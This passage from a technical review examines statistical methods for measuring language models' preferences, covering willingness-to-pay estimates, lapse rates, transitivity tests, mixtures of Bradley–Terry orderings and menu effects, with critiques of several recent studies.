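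Room prices ran from 1,600 to 3,200 dollars, so no pair differed by more than 1,600. Llama's values for the club and for cancellation are above that maximum, which makes them extrapolations. The value for the club also depended on the prompt's wording. When the researchers removed a fairly detailed description of the club's breakfast and evening cocktails, it fell from 1,874 to 864 dollars.

At temperature 0, a language model should give nearly the same answer each time it sees the same pair, so the randomness in the fitted model can't describe variation between repeated runs. Reusens and colleagues argue that it reflects unobserved variation across the 240 dilemmas. On this reading, a predicted probability of 70% means that the language model chose the higher-scoring room in about 70% of pairs with a similar gap in score, not in 70% of repeated runs on one pair.

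Suppose one model answers at random, choosing the better room in each pair with 70% probability. Another always gives the same answer to a given pair but follows a rule that the weighted sum leaves out, such as rejecting any expensive room without free cancellation. This rule agrees with the weighted sum in 70% of pairs. With one answer per pair, the two models could produce similar fits. Repeating some pairs at temperature 1 would distinguish them, because only the first model's answers would vary. Where raw token scores are available, as for Buchanan and Foster's open models, the evaluator can calculate the sampling noise exactly and attribute the remaining misfit to errors in the formula.

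Perfectly consistent choices cause a different problem, because the fit then has no best finite price coefficient. When the prompt described the user as a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so larger coefficients always fit better. The choices still show that none of the features was worth the price differences on offer.

The formula also becomes unstable when price has little effect on the choices, because it then divides by a price coefficient close to zero. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access was 92,562 dollars a night, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. Adding three earlier choices of expensive rooms to the prompt made the price coefficient positive and every estimated willingness to pay negative. In both cases, it is more accurate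 to report that price had little effect than to give a dollar amount.

Reusens and colleagues also tried four smaller models but left them out because these models tended to choose the first room, made choices that fitted the formula poorly, or appeared to prefer higher prices. The finding that models have interpretable values therefore applies to the three models that passed this screening.

### Lapses and short planning

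Choices can also depart from a preference because the model sometimes ignores the options. A common way to allow for this is to assume that with probability $\lambda$ the model lapses and picks at random:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\lambda}{2} + \frac{1-\lambda}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

Lapses make large preferences look much weaker but barely change small ones, whereas a higher temperature shrinks all log odds in proportion. If an evaluator ignores a lapse rate of 4%, a true gap of 0.5 looks like 0.48, while a true gap of 6 looks like 3.8. An evaluator therefore needs some very lopsided pairs to estimate the lapse rate. If the model picks the worse option in about 2% of runs however bad that option is, lapses are a likely explanation. A single pair with a 95% win rate isn't enough to tell, because it fits either a gap of 2.9 without lapses or an unlimited gap with a lapse rate of 10%.

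Abels and colleagues estimate lapses together with preferences in three games: one where players contribute to a common fund, one where they try to avert a collective loss, and one where they draw on a shared resource. The model's preferences are weights on its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The method also allows for imprecise choices, a tendency to repeat the previous action, a lower weight on later rounds, and a probability that the model looks only one step ahead.

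Leaving out these habits could distort the estimated preferences. A player who takes a lot from a shared resource in the first round may care little about others, or may not have considered what will be left later. In the final round, looking one step ahead is the same as planning to the end, so choices in that round help to separate selfishness from limited planning.

The researchers gave the models 24 persona descriptions with different priorities. Estimating preferences and habits together gave better predictions of unseen choices than assuming perfect planning, and a model fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. Better predictions don't guarantee that each estimate is right, because a low weight on others and a short planning horizon can still compensate for each other, much as beliefs and utilities can in Helzner's work.

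Abels and colleagues also gave the same personas 15 established tests of social and environmental preferences. Preferences estimated from these tests did not consistently predict what the models did in the games. A scale can therefore summarise a model's answers to direct questions well but predict its choices poorly when several aims conflict and other players respond.

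## Choice experiments: does one preference scale fit?

A fitting procedure returns a score for every option even if no single scale explains the choices. One check is to compare options three at a time. Suppose a model chooses A over B in 90% of runs and B over C in 70%. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to do so at least as often as the larger of the other two shares, here 90%. If the model chooses A over C in 60% of runs, it violates the strong condition even though it satisfies the weak one and its majority choices form no cycle.

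The strong condition holds whenever the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two scores and rises with it, as in the Bradley–Terry model and the Thurstone model with equal variances. The gap between A and C is the sum of the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C, so it is at least as large as either.

Other kinds of chooser have lower limits. If each option has its own spread of bell-curve noise, A must beat C at least as often as the smaller of A's share against B and B's share against C, because the combined spread for A and C can't exceed the sum of the combined spreads for the other two pairs. If the model draws a random ordering in each run, A beats C in every run that ranks A above B and B above C, which is at least 90% + 70% − 100% = 60% of runs.

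| Chooser | Lowest share for A over C |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair | 50% |
| Random draws from several orderings | 60% |
| One scale, separate noise spread for each option | 70% |
| One scale, same noise for every option | 90% |

A model that follows the ordering ABC in 60% of runs, CAB in 30% and BCA in 10% produces exactly the shares in the example. A mix of orderings can also break the weak condition. If A beats B in 60% of runs and B beats C in 60%, A could beat C in as few as 20%. C would then usually beat A, and the majority preferences would form a cycle.

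### Seven models and fifty items

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether one scale could explain the pairwise choices of seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Two of their tasks have correct answers. In these, the model picks which of two American cities has more people or which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two tasks call for judgement. In these, the model picks the funnier of two jokes or decides which of two people a runaway car should hit, in dilemmas from an online experiment, the Moral Machine. Each task has 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs.

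The researchers used four wordings of each question, showed every pair in both orders and labelled the items with random letters. Reasoning models could think first, and only their final choice counted.

To test whether one scale fits, they ranked the items by average win rate and took every set of three. In each set, they measured how far the share for the highest- and lowest-ranked items fell below the larger of the other two pairs' shares, counting zero if it was not lower. They then averaged these shortfalls across all sets. Sampling error alone makes this average positive, so they compared it with the averages from 1,000 simulated datasets. To simulate the data, they assumed that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two items' average win rates, and fitted the rising curve closest to the real data. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose average shortfall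 is at least as large as the real one.

The test rejected a single preference scale for nearly every model and task. When the researchers repeated it separately for each combination of wording and order, the shortfall still exceeded the benchmark every time. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. The 0.02-point excess is statistically significant but has no practical importance.

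The benchmark only approximates "any single scale". Suppose two items each beat the 48 others every time, and one of them beats the other 95% of the time. Their average win rates differ by less than two points. Two middling items could differ by more than that in average win rate and still each win about half of their comparisons with each other, so no single curve fits both pairs. Chawla and colleagues derive their curve for scores close to the mean. When scores are more widely spread, the simulated shortfalls can be too large or too small.

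### What the controls leave open

A position effect remains when the order is held fixed, and it can produce a cycle even if the model has a single preference scale. Suppose X, Y and Z have scores of 0, 0.75 and 1.5, always appear in that order, and the first item in any pair gains 1 in log odds. Then X beats Y 56% of the time, Y beats Z 56% of the time, and Z beats X 62% of the time. The pooled data avoid this problem because they balance the two orders, but they combine four wordings, and the model might have a different scale for each. A test with the wording fixed and the orders balanced would exclude both explanations.

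Labels cause a similar problem. In the paper's printed algorithm, the software randomly assigns two letters to each pair of items and keeps them for every wording and order. A model that favours one letter would then favour the same item in all runs of that pair. If item A should beat item C with odds of 2.25 to 1, but the letter assigned to A divides its odds by three, A wins only 43% of the time. According to the paper, its results hold after controlling for labels, but the only control is this random assignment.

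A broader problem is that Chawla and colleagues use "random utility" to mean independent noise, with the same distribution for every option, around one scale. They conclude that their test rules out all random utility models, including Thurstone's. But Mazeika and colleagues, whose work they cite as an example, gave each outcome its own variance, and such a model can violate the strong condition. The broader random utility model, in which orderings vary from run to run, can also violate it, and the proposed explanation is a model of this kind.

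Some of the choices look hard to reconcile with a single scale, even with separate variances. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Unless this cycle comes from sampling error or a label effect, a single scale with independent bell-curve noise cannot explain it.

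### A mixture of Bradley–Terry scales

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model holds several consistent preference orderings and uses a different one from run to run, because it learned from text by millions of authors with conflicting values. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) similarly describes models before fine-tuning as picking one author at random and following that author's first choice. This makes several orderings plausible, but evidence for them still has to come from the model's choices.

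In the mixture Bradley–Terry model, each run picks scale $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. With probability $\alpha_k$ it then chooses at random, and otherwise it follows the scale:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right].$$

The researchers allowed up to five scales and used a prior that favours fewer. They summarise the result as an effective number of orderings, which is the exponential of the entropy of the weights $\pi_k$. Five equal weights give 5, while weights of 59%, 26% and 15% give about 2.6. An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly.

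| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

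In eight of the 28 cases, the fit found a single scale even though the transitivity test had rejected one. OLMo's choices about half-lives exceeded the benchmark by 7.7 points, one of the largest excesses in the study. A single Bradley–Terry scale with random picks always satisfies the strong condition, so the fitted model does not explain these violations. At the other extreme, values such as 4.89 are close to the limit of five, and a higher limit might have produced more orderings.

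Chawla and colleagues checked for overfitting by hiding a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting their shares from the rest. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as one scale, with or without random picks. This is good evidence that the extra scales capture something systematic, since label effects specific to each pair could not have improved predictions for the hidden pairs. The gains were largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine. They were small or absent on jokes and populations, although the fitted mixture had several orderings for most models on those topics too.

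A single scale was also a weak baseline. Five scales for 50 items have about 250 free parameters, compared with 49 for one Bradley–Terry scale. A Thurstone model with separate variances has 98 and might account for some of the same patterns. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver third among the 50 cities on scales with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st on the scale with the greatest weight. The model could have several orderings of American cities, or its answers about Denver could be unusually variable. The researchers call the results on factual tasks "structured confusion".

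### What pair shares can't separate

If each comparison is a separate draw, the only information in the data is how often each item beat each other item, and the paper's likelihood depends only on that. As the earlier examples showed, the same pair shares can fit very different sets of orderings, so the fitted scales depend on assuming that each one follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

Even that assumption is not always enough. Suppose a model follows one scale in a share $\pi$ of its runs, with $\pi$ above one half, and the exact reverse in the rest. If $q$ is the chance that the first scale favours item $i$ over $j$, the observed share is

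$$\pi q + (1-\pi)(1-q) = (1-\pi) + (2\pi-1)\,q.$$

This equals the share from the first scale alone with a rate of random picks $\alpha = 2(1-\pi)$. A model that follows a moral ranking in 60% of runs and its reverse in 40% therefore gives the same pair shares as a model that has only the first ranking and picks at random 80% of the time, so no number of comparisons could distinguish them. In the Moral Machine task, a model could also produce a reversed scale simply by mistakenly naming the person to save instead of the person to sacrifice in some runs.

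Chawla and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with known scales. It recovered a single scale almost perfectly. With five scales, the correlation between true and estimated scores was 0.95, but most of the error fell on the scales with small weights, and the method underestimated how many picks were random. It failed when random picks dominated or when many scales were closely correlated. They claim reliable recovery for up to four scales, but they report tests with only one, two, three and five. All the artificial data came from the mixture model itself, so the tests don't show how often the method would report several orderings for a chooser that doesn't fit that model.

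The researchers acknowledge part of this problem. They say their data cannot distinguish several orderings from correlated noise, which would arise if a model's output in one run happened to focus on age and the scores of all the elderly people rose together. They also say the fitted scales need independent confirmation, perhaps from the models' reasoning or internal activations. They mean only that the models behave as if they had such orderings.

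### Two models with similar averages

On the Moral Machine, Gemma 4's single scale favors saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The human votes split into three scales. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembles Gemma 4's (rank correlation 0.68). A second, with 26%, favors saving doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. Several scales are plausible here because the votes come from many people. Gemma 3, an older model from the same company, matches neither pattern, and its overall ranking is almost unrelated to Gemma 4's (correlation 0.06).

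Chawla and colleagues then compared pairs of models by their overall rankings and by their fitted scales. Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS have similar overall rankings, but some of their scales disagree. Some scales also agree between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, even though their overall rankings are dissimilar. An evaluator who compared only the overall rankings would miss both patterns.

The second pattern is weaker evidence than the first because it allows so many comparisons. Two models with five scales each have 25 pairs of scales. For unrelated rankings of 50 items, the rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.14, so the best of 25 independent pairs would reach almost 0.3 by chance. Both patterns also depend on the fitted scales being real.

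### Moral values and token probabilities

A second study avoids sampling error by reading token probabilities. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models with reasoning turned off (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick) which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs included a boy setting traps for stray cats and an ambassador mocking Americans. Each wrong violates one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness, so a complete set has 21 pairs. Six levels of severity, two orders of presentation and five models gave 60 sets.

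The researchers applied three tests to each set:

| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking, each pair at least 50% in its favour | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, each pair at least 90% in its favour | 8 of 60 |
| Any mixture of orderings | 13 of 60 |

For the last test, a computer listed all 5,040 orderings of the seven principles and searched for weights that reproduced the 21 probabilities. The search covers every mixture that Chawla and colleagues could fit, including the random picks. So in 47 of the 60 sets, no such mixture reproduces the choices, however many scales it has.

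In both studies, one scale with constant noise often described the choices poorly, although Wasson and colleagues did not test the strong condition itself. The studies reached different conclusions about the remedy, perhaps partly because they used different models, questions and readouts, and perhaps partly because the mixture test is strict. If a model chooses A over B and B over C with probability 0.99 and A over C with probability 0.95, it passes the 90% test but fails the mixture test, which requires at least 0.98. Llama 4 had a set with this combination of results. The number of sets that fail by such small margins depends on the numerical tolerance, but the paper prints a placeholder instead of its value.

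Position effects may matter even more. Swapping the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons, and it almost reversed one of Grok's rankings. Because Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, a position effect on a single scale could produce failures like those above. They published the probabilities, so anyone could average the log odds over the two orders within each severity level and repeat the tests.

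When the paper averages all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models pass both the 50% test and the mixture test. Gemini passes the mixture test on its averages even though it failed on every separate set. An average of mixtures is always another mixture, so the average must pass this test if every set does, but it can also pass when every set fails. The researchers call this an aggregation artifact. They state that the average rankings match no individual set, but GPT-5.2's average ranking is identical to its ranking at the fourth severity level, in both orders.

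### Adding a third option

The Luce rule predicts that the odds between two options stay the same when more options are added, which pair data can't test. Buchanan and Foster tested the prediction by adding a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the original two. They report an index, $I = 2/(1+e^{|D|})$, where $D$ is the change in log odds between the original two. The odds change by a factor of $2/I - 1$, so an index of 1 means no change.

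The table converts their average index for five of the twelve models. Because of the averaging, each factor is a lower bound on the average change. The last column shows how many points of expected return would have the same effect, which is the change in log odds divided by the model's scale $\kappa$ from the previous section.

| Model | Index | Odds change by a factor of | Equivalent return (points) |
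|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 15 | 1.8 |

Llama has the best index of the twelve models and Gemma 4 the worst, but Gemma 4 does better than Llama when they are compared in units of return, because Llama's odds hardly respond to anything, including the returns. Sampling error also lowers the index for the models that Buchanan and Foster sampled. With 20 answers in each order and nearly even odds, the index would average about 0.8 even if the true odds never changed. The figures for Llama and Gemma 4 have no sampling error because the researchers read those models' raw scores.

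The same models rarely produced cycles. For every model, at least 86% of the triples that could reveal a cycle were consistent, and the share was usually above 95%. So a model can keep a stable ranking of portfolios while the strength of its preferences depends on the menu.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a larger test on Jev, a commercial model that sorts texts into categories and returns a probability for each category on a list. The researchers measured the odds of the right category against its strongest alternative. Because noise inflates the observed changes in these odds, they ran each list twice, estimated the noise from the differences between repeats, and subtracted it.

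Adding an unrelated category typically changed the odds by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3, although that category received at most 0.1% of the probability. Adding a paraphrase of the rival changed them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. For a small open language model that read the whole list in its prompt, the factors were 2 to 3. The odds barely changed for a third model, which scores each category separately. These changes seem to come from reading the options together, and removing order effects would not be enough to prevent them. *Prism-1* (2026) points out that a model can give the same answer for every order of the options and still violate the Luce rule.

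Adding the paraphrase recreates the red bus problem. The right category had 65.6% of the probability before the paraphrase was added. The Luce rule predicts a fall to about 49%, but the share fell only to 64.0%. The paraphrase took most of its share from the original wording, as expected of a duplicate option, but it got only about a third of their combined probability instead of half.

Some of these changes also conflict with random orderings. Under any fixed mixture of orderings, adding an option can't raise the share of an existing one. If an unrelated category takes almost no share and the odds between the original options still change, one of their shares must have risen. For example, changing even odds by a factor of 1.2 raises one option from 50% to about 55%. Rajput and colleagues leave a direct test to future work, but their figures already suggest a violation. For Gemma 4, a fifteenfold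 change in the odds from an even split would fit a mixture of orderings only if the worst portfolio took at least 47% of the choices.

Neither study found the attraction effect known from consumer research. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines it as a rise in preference for one option after a decoy is added that is worse than that option but not worse than the other. Buchanan and Foster's third portfolio was worse than both originals, so it could not test for the effect. In Jev's case, a category similar to the rival took probability from it, which is the opposite of attraction.

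### Data that would separate the explanations

Noise and several orderings are easiest to tell apart when a model makes two choices under one draw. Of the two models described earlier, one has a single moral ranking but picks at random 80% of the time, and the other reverses its ranking in 40% of runs. Suppose both rankings are strict and place $a$ above $b$ and $c$ above $d$.

| | One ranking, 80% random picks | Ranking in 60% of runs, reverse in 40% |
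|---|---|---|
| Chooses $a$ over $b$ | 60% | 60% |
| Chooses $c$ over $d$ | 60% | 60% |
| Both choices agree with the ranking, or neither does | 52% | 100% |

Fifty runs would be plenty to tell these two apart if the random picks are independent. The evaluator could get both choices from two continuations of one reasoning text, as described earlier. A control should use two continuations from different reasoning texts. Any agreement above the control's level would come from something the two choices share, either a distinct ordering or correlated noise. To tell those apart, the evaluator could check whether the reasoning texts fall into a few groups, each with its own stable ranking.

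To test for menu effects, the evaluator would add a clearly worse third option to a handful of pairs, balance the positions on both menus, and record the share of every option. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) uses a similar layout, giving one option's share before and after a decoy is added, along with the decoy's own share. A change in the odds between the original two options is enough to reject the Luce rule, but only a rise in one of their shares rejects every fixed mixture of orderings. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 runs per menu. If token probabilities are available and the model answers immediately, the evaluator can read the rise from them without sampling.

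Chawla and colleagues' existing data could be used for further tests. If $p_{xy} + p_{yz} - p_{xz}$ exceeds 1 by more than sampling error for any three items, no mixture of orderings can explain the choices. If it never does, a mixture may still fail to explain them, because choices among more than five options must also meet further conditions, as Wasson and colleagues note. A Thurstone model with separate variances could be compared with the mixture on the same hidden pairs. Fitting the mixture to artificial choices from that Thurstone model would show how many orderings the method reports when there is only one scale.
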